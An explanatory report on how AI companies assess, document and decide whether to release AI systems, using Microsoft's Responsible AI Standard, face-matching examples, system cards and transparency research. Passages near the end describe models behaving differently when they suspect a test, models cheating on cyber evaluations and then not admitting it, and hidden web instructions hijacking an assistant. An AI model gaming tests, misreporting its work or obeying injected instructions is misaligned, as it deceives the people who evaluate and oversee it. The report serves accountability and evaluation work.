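Both methods depend on people with an interest in the result. A product team knows its system best, but a team close to launch has a reason to see the system as ordinary, since classifying it as a sensitive use means more work and perhaps delay. Microsoft has added quality checks to its automatic routing of generative AI projects, but the routing still depends on staff giving accurate answers.

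Developers also test their own models against their own thresholds, and the results can be a matter of opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that reaching this conclusion with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

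General-purpose models are harder to review because nobody can list everything people will use them for. Microsoft built much of version 2 of its Standard around intended uses, an approach that suits single-purpose products better than general assistants. When the company analysed conversations with its Copilot assistant, it found that nearly one in five health conversations involved people assessing their own symptoms. People can use an assistant as a medical adviser or a companion even if its developer never marketed it as one.

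Microsoft has tried to deal with this by rewriting its Standard. Core requirements now apply to every model, platform and application, and extra "scenario" requirements apply in specific cases such as agents, sensitive interactions and frontier models. A team building an assistant may therefore face extra requirements because of how the product works, even if its stated purpose is harmless. For frontier models, the scenario requirements lead teams to the same expectations as Microsoft's capability framework, so one process covers both ways of sorting.

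A product can also change after staff have classified it correctly. Under version 2 of the Standard, Microsoft required teams to update the impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. A team that adds memory to a chatbot already on general sale could regard the change as an improvement to an existing use and read those rules as allowing it to wait for the yearly update.

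Google looks for changes in the model itself. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release and checks later versions as they finish further training. It repeats the full assessment if a version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. This should work well for retrained models but may work less well when a product team connects an old model to new tools, although Google tries to test models with likely additions. The company may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

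Usage rules also tend to follow new features. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, and in October 2026 it added controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously, after a year in which Claude was used for longer and more independent work.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI launched its Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to catch such features earlier. The programme examines new capabilities whose risks formal policy may not yet cover, such as memory and agents that operate a computer for the user. It gives product teams early guidance based on the company's general AI principles, and Microsoft can later turn that guidance into requirements in the Standard. But early guidance probably binds a team less than a formal requirement, and it can only cover capabilities that someone at the company has already noticed.

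In their published safety frameworks, most developers do not promise to look for unfamiliar dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattack.

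## Carrying out an impact assessment

Once a company decides that a system needs review, someone has to work out whom it could hurt and what to do about it. Under version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft required a written impact assessment for every AI system. Microsoft (2022) published its blank form, which other companies can copy. In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) works through the example of a fictional hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds and schedule nurses.

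### Filling in the form

The team first names the system, its authors, its reviewers and the planned release dates. It describes the system in plain language for a reader who understands AI but has never seen it. It also lists the countries and languages the system will cover, because laws, customs and speech differ between them.

The team next identifies the system's intended uses and records who will use it, for what purpose and where. To find these uses, the team lists every use it can imagine, however outlandish, and sorts the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. In the hospital example, allocating beds is an intended use. An insurer refusing claims because a patient stayed longer than predicted is an unsupported use, and an employee hacking in to change nurses' shifts is misuse. The hospital team decided that all the uses on its list were sensitive and reported the system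 to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

The team then assesses each intended use separately. If customers could use a platform in many settings, Microsoft lets the team assess just one or a few examples. This keeps the task manageable, but the most adaptable systems could get the least thorough assessments.

For each use, the team explains why the system is fit for purpose, meaning that it solves the problem. Software that detects smiles is not fit for measuring emotion, since people can smile without being happy. Software that estimates age from a face is not suitable for checking whether a customer may legally buy controlled substances. Microsoft accepts many kinds of evidence, from experiments to marketing reports, and the form sets no minimum.

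The table of stakeholders, benefits and harms is one of the most important parts of the form. Of the ten prompts Microsoft gives teams, six cover people who deal with the system directly, such as users, the people it evaluates and malicious actors. The other four cover people it affects indirectly, such as bystanders and family members. The hospital team listed emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately, because the system predicts less accurately for emergencies and the staff handling them are under more stress. The team left out past patients, whose anonymised records had trained the system, reasoning that the finished system could not affect them.

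The team must also specify the data it needs for the intended uses, people and places. For example, a model trained on British hospital records needs retraining before a hospital in another country relies on it.

For human oversight, the team names the people who will run the system and states what each is responsible for. It also picks one of five descriptions of their role, which range from only responding to error alerts to having to approve every output. Under the Standard, Microsoft requires these people to understand when to override the system and how to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The team has to test whether they do, in realistic conditions with a nearly finished version of the system.

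The team then considers how the system could fail and how people could misuse it, deliberately or by accident. Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker, or imagining a very negative news story about the product. A team building a filter that blocks suspicious websites might realise that site owners could trigger warnings on their competitors' pages.

Finally, the team lists all the harms in one table and matches them to the Standard's 17 goals, each with its own requirements. The hospital team noticed that low-income patients might have gone home early because they could not afford to stay. The system could learn from those records to predict short stays for poorer patients, who might then lose access to a bed. The team planned to compare predictions across income groups and change the design if it found a gap.

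The harms table has no column for how likely or how severe a harm is. Reviewers sign off by entering their names, the date and any comments, and by confirming that people with different expertise contributed. At a minimum, the team's own product manager checks that the form is complete. Microsoft also requires any approvals the team's division calls for, but the form has no question about whether the remaining harms are acceptable. A company that copies the form should add that question and a field for the name of the person who answers it.

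### Timing and release criteria

In version 2 of the Standard, Microsoft required approval before development starts, then reviews every year, for each new intended use, and before each new release stage. Early approval matters because a team that has spent a year on a product will be reluctant to abandon it. But nobody can measure the error rate of a system that does not exist yet, so the first assessment is mostly prediction. In the review before each release stage, reviewers can compare those predictions with test results.

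Teams also set release criteria, the results a system should achieve before launch. A team documents any minimum performance level the system should reach for every demographic group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. If the system misses these targets, the team must reconsider the design, document any justifiable reasons for the remaining differences and tell customers about them. If the system misses a target for human oversight, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until someone can close it.

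None of these rules expressly forbids a release. Microsoft's reviewers may well block products in practice, but the text of version 2 allows a team to miss its own target and still launch. Some Microsoft teams have adopted firmer rules. Microsoft reports that the team behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on its websites, halts deployment if automated tests show that the assistant's answers fall below the team's quality bar.

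### The 2026 Standard

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard for 2026. The new version has separate chapters for Microsoft's roles as developer and deployer. The Developer Chapter covers the models, platform services and applications that Microsoft builds, including custom work for customers. The Deployer Chapter is new to the Standard and covers other companies' AI applications when Microsoft gives them to its staff or offers them through its own websites and products.

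The Developer Chapter contains the core and scenario requirements. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its features or uses call for further assessment. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the company is moving towards continuous assessment because an agent's risks can change as it interacts with users and other systems.

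Teams working under the Deployer Chapter start with the original developer's documentation. They may not proceed with a restricted use, and a sensitive use goes to review. They then consider how the application could go wrong in their own setting, estimate the likelihood and impact of the risks where appropriate, and reduce those risks. They also record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Those last steps cover much of what the 2022 form leaves out, at least for software that Microsoft gets from others.

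Microsoft has described the new Standard in its reports but does not appear to have published the text. Version 2 is therefore the latest version publicly available in full, and outsiders cannot check whether its timing rules still apply.

### A worked example: face matching

Suppose a company sells face-matching software for two intended uses. An office uses it to control entry, and a police force uses it to search a million photographs for a suspect.

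A false match occurs when the software treats two different people as the same person. Suppose this happens once in every million comparisons between strangers. At the office door, employees show a badge and the camera compares their face with the one photograph on file for that badge. A thief with a stolen badge would get past this one-to-one check once in a million attempts.

The police search makes a million comparisons instead of one. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

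1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If *p* is one in a million and *N* is one million, the average number of false matches per search, *Np*, is 1, and the result is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

| Check | Photographs compared | False match rate | Average false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office door, face and badge | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| Office door, face only | 2,000 | 1 in a million | 0.002 | 0.2% |
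| Police search | 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| Police search, group with a higher error rate | 1 million | 5 in a million | 5 | 99.3% |
| Police search, smaller database | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| Police search, better software | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Removing the badge makes the door 2,000 times easier for a stranger to get through, although the software has not changed. An assessment that reports only the false match rate would not show this.

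Now suppose the police run 1,000 searches a year. The suspect's photograph is in the database half the time, and the software finds it in 95% of those cases. That gives 475 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones. Roughly two-thirds of the matches are wrong, even though the software makes a false match only once in a million comparisons.

Real comparisons are not fully independent, because a blurred image or a common-looking face can produce many false matches in one search while other searches produce none. If the average stays at one false match per search, this clustering means that fewer than 63% of searches return any false match, but some return a long list of innocent people. Poor camera images may also raise the average, so the company should test with the kind of images that police actually use.

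For door access, wrongful refusals matter more than false matches. If the software fails to recognise employees 1% of the time, someone who enters 440 times a year is turned away about four times. Someone in a group with a 3% failure rate is turned away about 13 times. If the group is small, the office-wide average could hide this difference.

The team can now fill in the harms table and attach a release criterion to each row:

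| Harm | People most affected | Mitigation | Release criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the wrong person | People in the database, especially in groups with more false matches | Smaller database; trained reviewers; no arrest on a match alone | At most a 1% chance of a false match per search, for every group |
| Police miss the suspect | Victims of crime | Image quality checks; other lines of inquiry | Finds at least 90% of suspects who are in the database, with no group more than 3 points below another |
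| The door refuses an employee | Groups the software recognises less well | A staffed desk or a code as an alternative | At most 1% refusals in every group |
| Police track protesters or journalists | Anyone a camera can see | No live camera searches; a case number for each search | Contract terms and a working audit log in place before launch |

The criteria for arrests and missed suspects conflict, because requiring a closer resemblance before the software reports a match reduces false matches but makes the software miss more suspects. The team needs to set both targets before it sees the test results, or it may choose whichever numbers the product meets.

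The 1% limit on false matches is also hard to verify. For a database of a million photographs, the software needs a false match rate of about one in 100 million. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would need around 300 million independent comparisons without an error for each group. Photographs of 25,000 people provide that many pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each face appears in thousands of them. If the database is limited to 10,000 photographs, the existing software meets the 1% limit, and testing that takes only about 3 million comparisons per group.

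More accurate software would track protesters more effectively, so the company has to limit who may use it and for what. On these numbers, the company could sell the door system if it meets the refusal target, but it should not offer the million-photograph search.

Monitoring has to continue after launch. Microsoft gives the example of an infrared login camera that failed five times as often at weekends, when people logged in from places with more infrared light. A test in a single office on weekdays would not have revealed the problem.

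### Human rights impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment measures a product or business against internationally recognised rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. Companies usually commission it from outside specialists. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles, the assessors should consult people who may be affected and give particular attention to the most vulnerable.

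The clearest account of such an assessment shaping an AI product concerns a Google service, in development in 2019, for identifying celebrities in film and television footage. Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee write in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that Google commissioned an assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, during development. The finished product could recognise only people on a predefined list, which Google Cloud restricted to celebrities such as certain actors and athletes. 9to5Google reported that customers could not add anyone to the list and that celebrities could opt out.

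These limits remove the most obvious danger, that a customer uploads photographs of an ex-partner or a crowd and searches for them. A short list also means fewer false matches, as the smaller police database does. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) says Google built BSR's recommendations into key elements of the service, but that some human rights risks remained. Google says BSR's advice was essential in shaping the product and its policies. Both parties had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and Google might have chosen some of the limits anyway.

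Microsoft has also commissioned broader assessments, whose effects are harder to trace. It credits a 2018 assessment of AI in general with helping to establish its approach to AI governance. In 2024 it commissioned another on generative AI, which covered newer capabilities such as autonomy and handling several types of media. In its account of the 2024 assessment, Microsoft describes what the assessors examined but lists no resulting changes. In one financial year, Microsoft carried out two corporate assessments, one on generative AI and one on its operations, supply chain and services. It built its human rights report around five priority areas that emerged from this work.

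| Assessment | Subject | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | AI in general | Helped establish the company's approach to AI governance |
| BSR for Google, 2019 | One celebrity recognition service, before launch | Recommendations built into the product and its policies |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Generative AI | No specific changes listed in the company's 2026 report |

The three assessments differ in ways that probably matter. BSR studied one product before it was finished, so Google could turn its advice into technical limits. A review of a whole field of technology can influence company policy, but outsiders will struggle to link it to any decision about a particular product.

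A company can also fail to say publicly whether it followed a recommendation. In its 2023 assessment of technology licensed to US police, Foley Hoag advised Microsoft to assess its military contracts, according to a shareholder statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *59 Microsoft shareholders publish powerful exempt solicitation*. The shareholders complained that Microsoft had never publicly confirmed doing so. Microsoft may have done so privately, but the people its customers could harm have no way of knowing. The campaign group Open MIC argued in *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* that the assessment itself fell short of the UN principles.

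### The academic critique

Researchers have three main objections to impact assessments that companies run themselves.

The company decides what counts as an impact. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a measure that assessors construct and may only partly reflect the harm people suffer. A false match rate is easy to measure, for example, but it leaves out the night an innocent person spends in a cell or the job they lose afterwards. Similarly, the team in Microsoft's hospital example excluded past patients because the system could not affect their care, but some of them might object to a company training a commercial product on their medical records.

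The people an AI system affects often take no part in assessing its impact. Microsoft tells teams to invite colleagues with different expertise to the sessions where they identify stakeholders and harms. In the hospital example, employees imagine what patients might want. Microsoft does accept conversations with stakeholders and focus groups as evidence of fitness for purpose, and in version 2 of the Standard it recommends working with members of the groups at risk of worse service. But it doesn't require this, so a team can complete a valid assessment without speaking to any of them.

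Nobody outside the company can contest the result. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Moss, Watkins and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, argues that accountability requires a forum, meaning a body that can question the developer, judge its answers and impose consequences. Microsoft's reviewers can question a team, but they work for the same company. A tenant locked out by a face recognition door has no right to see or challenge the assessment.

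The legal scholar Selbst (2021) is more optimistic in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. He argues that even imperfect assessments can produce records for future policymakers and gradually make engineers more used to thinking about social harm. He expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to weaken assessments, even when the law requires them. For instance, a lawyer may advise a team not to write down a harm that a plaintiff could later cite. But regulators cannot do without the company's cooperation, because only the company has the information an assessment needs.

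Companies can also reasonably argue that early drafts contain trade secrets and security weaknesses, and that employees write more frankly for colleagues than for the public. This justifies withholding some details, but a company could still publish a summary, as Google did with BSR's assessment, or let an independent reviewer read the full version. Microsoft holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Such certification gives outsiders some assurance that a company has a working process, but it gives people affected by a particular product no way to dispute the company's decision on it.

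### Whether assessments change products

The evidence that assessments change products consists mostly of case studies that companies chose to publish. For example, Microsoft's *Principles and approach* reports that the team behind Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites, identified privacy risks and the danger that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the assistant. The team tested realistic attacks, added several layers of protection and launched the feature as a preview with user controls. But security engineers might have done much of this without an assessment, and companies have little reason to publish a case in which the assessment failed.

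Research on government offers a more independent comparison. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan studied two US departments that planned to use radio chips in travel documents and had the same legal duty to assess the effect on privacy. The Department of Homeland Security took the duty much more seriously than the State Department did, which Bamberger and Mulligan attributed partly to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise and some independence. The study covered only two departments and no companies, but it suggests that the same requirement can lead to very different assessments depending on who is responsible for them.

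Companies could easily provide better evidence by publishing how many reviews led a team to drop an intended use, change a design, delay a launch or cancel a product. Outside researchers could then take a sample of assessments and compare the first version of each with the product that customers received.

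## Documenting capabilities and limitations

Customers and the public rarely see a company's impact assessments, so they rely on the documents it publishes with a product. These should explain what the system can do, where it fails and how to use it safely. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, points out that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from a model's supplier to the institution that adopts it.

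### Who each document is for

| Document | Subject | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model: its characteristics, intended uses and test results | Developers choosing a model or building on it |
| System card | A model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards | Researchers, regulators, journalists and large customers |
| Transparency note | A Microsoft service: how it works, which settings matter and which uses to avoid | Customers building the service into their own systems |
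| Platform card | A Microsoft service that customers build on | Developers |
| Application card | A finished Microsoft application | Organisations that buy it and people who use it |

Researchers led by Margaret Mitchell proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard summary. In 2026, Microsoft began publishing platform and application cards, named after the categories in its rewritten Standard. The division makes sense because a hospital buying a finished assistant needs different facts from a programmer building one.

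Companies use the older labels "model card" and "system card" loosely, so readers should judge a report by its contents rather than its title. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5, while Anthropic calls its reports system cards even though they mostly describe the model.

### What Microsoft's Standard requires

In version 2 of its Standard, Microsoft required teams to write for two groups: people deciding whether to use a system for a particular task, and people building it into other systems. The documentation had to cover:

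- capabilities
- intended uses
- uses that need extra care or guidance
- settings and operating conditions for effective and responsible use
- limitations, including uses the system was not designed or evaluated for
- evidence of accuracy and performance, and how far those results apply to uses the team did not test

The last item is easy to neglect. Facial recognition software that matches passport photographs well may do much worse with images from a camera in a dim corridor. A customer who sees only the passport results could buy the software for use in those conditions.

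Teams also had to name any demographic groups for whom the system might miss its performance targets. They had to review the documents at the same points as the impact assessment, and whenever the system's functions changed or new evidence about its accuracy or safety emerged. If a system turned out to be unfit for an intended use, the team could withdraw that use and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. In each case, the team had to publish corrected documentation.

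For platform services sold to outside customers, Microsoft documents capabilities and limitations in a transparency note. It suggests that customers share the note with the people they use the system on, but does not require this.

### Setting up a face recognition door

In the transparency note for its face service, Microsoft lists controlling access to buildings as an approved use. It also advises customers to avoid settings where people have no choice about enrolling, so an office that wants to open its doors by face recognition alone should offer another way in.

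The office then has to choose a match threshold. The service gives each pair of faces a confidence score between 0 and 1 and reports a match if the score reaches the threshold. Microsoft warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

A companion page, Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, sets out the theoretical false match rate at each threshold. The rate is 1 in 10 at a threshold of 0.1 and falls tenfold with every further 0.1, so at the default of 0.5 it is 1 in 100,000. If *t* is the threshold, the false match rate is:

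*p* = 10^(−10*t*)

As in the earlier police example, the average number of false matches per attempt is *Np*, where *N* is now the number of enrolled employees. To keep this to at most one false match per 100 attempts, the office needs a threshold of at least (2 + log₁₀ *N*) / 10.

| Enrolled faces | Average false matches per stranger at the default of 0.5 | Threshold needed for one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
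| 200 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.8 |

At the default threshold, about one stranger in 50 would match an employee. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts this to one in 500, but the camera will also reject more employees, and Microsoft doesn't say how many. Its false match rates come from a single dataset and an older model than the one it recommends for people wearing masks, and it cautions that real results may differ.

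The office therefore has to run its own test, which Microsoft strongly recommends. It should collect correctly labelled images on site from a varied set of employees, try several thresholds, and count wrongful refusals and false matches for each group. This will measure wrongful refusals fairly well but false matches much less well, because 2,000 people make only about 2 million pairs, and the office would expect about two false matches among them at a threshold of 0.6. The office still depends on Microsoft's figures for such rare errors.

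In Microsoft's example of human review at a building entrance, a trained security officer decides whether to admit someone the system fails to recognise. This helps employees the system wrongly rejects, but the officer never examines a stranger it wrongly matches to an employee. Only a strict matching threshold or a second check, such as a badge, protects against that error. Microsoft recommends one-to-one matching for secure access to buildings.

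Other uses need a different balance. A banking app should use a high threshold and send a code to the customer's phone when the match fails. A photo gallery can use a low one, since its owner can easily discard pictures of other people. But a very low threshold produces so many poor matches that reviewers may become slower and less accurate.

For the best results, Microsoft recommends a face image of at least 200 by 200 pixels, with 100 pixels between the eyes and the head turned no more than 35 degrees from the camera. Neither document includes error rates by sex or skin colour, though Microsoft supplies a tool for customers to test fairness on their own data. One definition in the transparency note still contains the unfilled placeholder "insert purpose", which suggests that nobody checked it closely.

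### A system card for a model outsiders cannot test

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though few readers could try the model. The company thought it was important to document the model while developing the next generation for general release.

The card compares Mythos Preview with models that outsiders could use. On CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone with access to Opus 4.6 could rerun the test to check its score, but not Mythos Preview's.

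The descriptions of the tests are as important as the scores. On another benchmark, Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was now too easy to be informative. In a third test, the model had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did far better than earlier models, but almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already repaired. Anthropic had also left out the browser's sandbox, a defence that contains an attack. Someone who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that the model could routinely break into an up-to-date browser.

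External testers found that the model could complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. According to the card, this showed that the model could attack small networks with weak security and no active defences.

For biology, Anthropic reported the highest automated test score from several versions of the model, including one without safeguards. This is cautious, because testing only a version that refuses dangerous questions could understate the model's capabilities. Expert testers found the model strong at combining published research but weak at work that required new approaches. In a trial where biology graduates used it to plan a catastrophic scenario, every plan had critical shortcomings.

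Anthropic also admits to weaknesses in its process. Late in testing, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it increasingly relies on staff opinion for its judgements because the model does so well on the tests with clear scores. These admissions make the card more credible, but outsiders still cannot confirm the main results. They learn even less about the training data, which Anthropic describes only as a proprietary mix of public, private and machine-generated material.

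### Useful and useless limitations

The documents for Microsoft's face service and Mythos Preview describe limitations very differently. Microsoft writes that its service "has not been heavily tested with data containing minors under the age of 18". It gives the same warning about adults over 65, and tells customers to evaluate error rates thoroughly where these age groups predominate. A school can act on this by running its own test or choosing another system. However, the word "heavily" leaves the amount of testing unclear.

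Anthropic's card contains the sentence "Output quality varies by language." This is probably true of every language model, and it does not help a Polish or Swahili speaker decide whether to trust this one. Anthropic tested the model in several languages and reports results elsewhere in the card. The sentence would be useful if it named the weakest languages and stated how much worse the model performed in them.

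### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on the quality of company disclosures. The researchers scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

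| Area | Indicators | Average points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 34 | 9.2 | Training data, computing power, energy use |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | Capabilities, risks, safeguards, release stages |
| Use after release | 36 | 17.8 | Permitted users, enforcement statistics, incident reports |

The average total was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle.

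Most companies reported some tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added companies, and half as many companies submitted reports as the year before. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

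Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part, so the Index has no Microsoft score to compare with the company's transparency notes. The three highest scorers all mainly serve businesses, although one unnamed company that declined argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for such firms.

The Index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its products are safe or its statements are true. A company could earn a point for publishing its risk thresholds even if they were far too lax.

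### Late and missing documents

Good documentation is of little use if it arrives after customers have started relying on the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

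Some companies have also failed to publish documents that the law requires. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. The paper assessed five summaries from other developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open model, got top marks. Small teams had managed to publish summaries, so a lack of resources can hardly explain why the largest companies had not.

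### When a model recognises a test

Even a complete and timely document can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but such checks may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

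Good test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, although the suspicion does not necessarily make it behave better. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in ten of 1,000 test runs, a rate of 1%. It suspects a test in 960 runs and misbehaves in two of them. In the other 40 runs, it misbehaves in eight, a rate of 20%. If customers' ordinary work resembles those 40 runs, the overall rate of 1% greatly understates how often the model would misbehave in use. The 20% estimate is also uncertain because it comes from so few runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.

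A developer should report how often the model's output mentioned a possible test and give separate results for the runs where it did not. The developer can also look for test recognition that does not appear in the output. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs of such recognition and examined what happened when researchers suppressed those signs.

Models can also cheat on capability evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an Institute study of five leading models, with 475 test runs each. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the test software. When the testers asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. A system card should therefore explain how the developer looked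 for cheating and whether it removed the affected runs from the score.

### Judging a redacted document

Companies have good reasons to leave some details out of their documentation. Instructions for attacking an unrepaired flaw would help criminals, and details of a new training method would help rivals. The second reason deserves more suspicion, because a company can use commercial secrecy to hide weak evidence. Readers should check whether the company clearly states what it removed and why.

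They should then work out which conclusions depend on the missing material. Anthropic found that its models had improved unusually fast leading up to Mythos Preview, and had to consider whether AI was already speeding up its research. It concluded from interviews with the people involved that human researchers were responsible for the gains it could identify. It withheld the details as "research-sensitive" and acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

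Anthropic gave three other arguments. It said the trend reflected the contribution of earlier models rather than Mythos Preview. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of research. And when Anthropic investigated early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were smaller than staff had first thought. These arguments support the conclusion that Mythos Preview was not yet dramatically accelerating research, but they do not establish what caused the earlier gains. Anthropic's claim about that cause still depends mostly on evidence the public cannot see.

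Independent reviewers who read the full version can partly fill the gap. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the research advance, and the evaluation groups METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release. Such reviews are most useful when the reviewers explain what they saw and are free to publish their disagreements. Merely disclosing that outsiders took part provides much weaker evidence.

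Readers should also check for later corrections. One day after publishing the system card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It made a more important correction to a companion report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), three days after publication. In the changelog, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

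## Choosing between general release, restricted release and no release

After testing a model, a company has to decide who may use it. It can reach that decision by answering five questions in order:

1. What can the model do, according to the capability tests?
2. How well do its safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them?
3. How much harm would a release add to what people can already do?
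4. Who loses if the company restricts access?
5. Can the company reverse the release?

### Working through the questions

Capability tests show what testers managed to get a model to do, so its real ability may be greater. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a newer version had completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A company therefore needs a margin between its test results and the point at which it restricts a model. If the results are unclear, it should assume the model has the dangerous ability.

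A safeguard that works on most requests may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with an attack. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 95% by opening 30 accounts. Testers should therefore try to defeat the whole system, including the account checks.

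The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose a general release would cause 20 extra serious break-ins a month, while wider use by defenders would prevent five. Restricting the model then prevents a net 15 a month. If a rival makes a comparable model public after six months, the restriction has prevented a net 90 break-ins, plus any later ones that fail because defenders used the time to repair their software. But if wider use by defenders would have prevented more than 20 a month, the restriction does more harm than good.

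The choice also depends on what a company compares its model with. A company that compares each model only with the latest rival model will usually find a small difference, even if models become much more dangerous over several releases. In its biology tests, Anthropic instead compares its models with the tools available in 2023. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

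Restricting a model mostly disadvantages people outside the company's circle of partners. A small firm that supplies hospitals cannot use a model reserved for large companies to search its own code for flaws, and attackers may find them first. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that during a June 2026 dispute over the US government's role in deciding access, investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that it was hard to build with "a moving target".

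Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what users have already done with it. Attack code a customer wrote with the model in the first week keeps working until someone repairs the flaw it exploits. Before publishing weights, a company should ask whether the release would be acceptable with every safeguard removed.

| Capability tests | Safeguards | Added harm | Who loses from restriction | Reversible? | Option |
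|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Matter little | Little | Most users | Not essential | General release, possibly with open weights |
| Dangerous ability | Hold under sustained attack | Little | Many ordinary users | Yes, if hosted | General hosted service |
| Danger confined to one ability | Block that ability reliably | Large without the block | Specialists who need the ability | Yes, if hosted | Split release: block the ability for most users and vet those who need it |
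| Dangerous ability | Fail against determined attackers | Large | Defenders outside the chosen group | Partly | Selected partners or vetted applicants |
| Dangerous ability | Users could remove them | Large | People who need to run the model privately | No | Hosted access only, for everyone or for vetted users |
| Model escapes control in tests | Company cannot contain it | Large or unknown | Everyone who would benefit | Perhaps not | No release, and tight limits on internal use |

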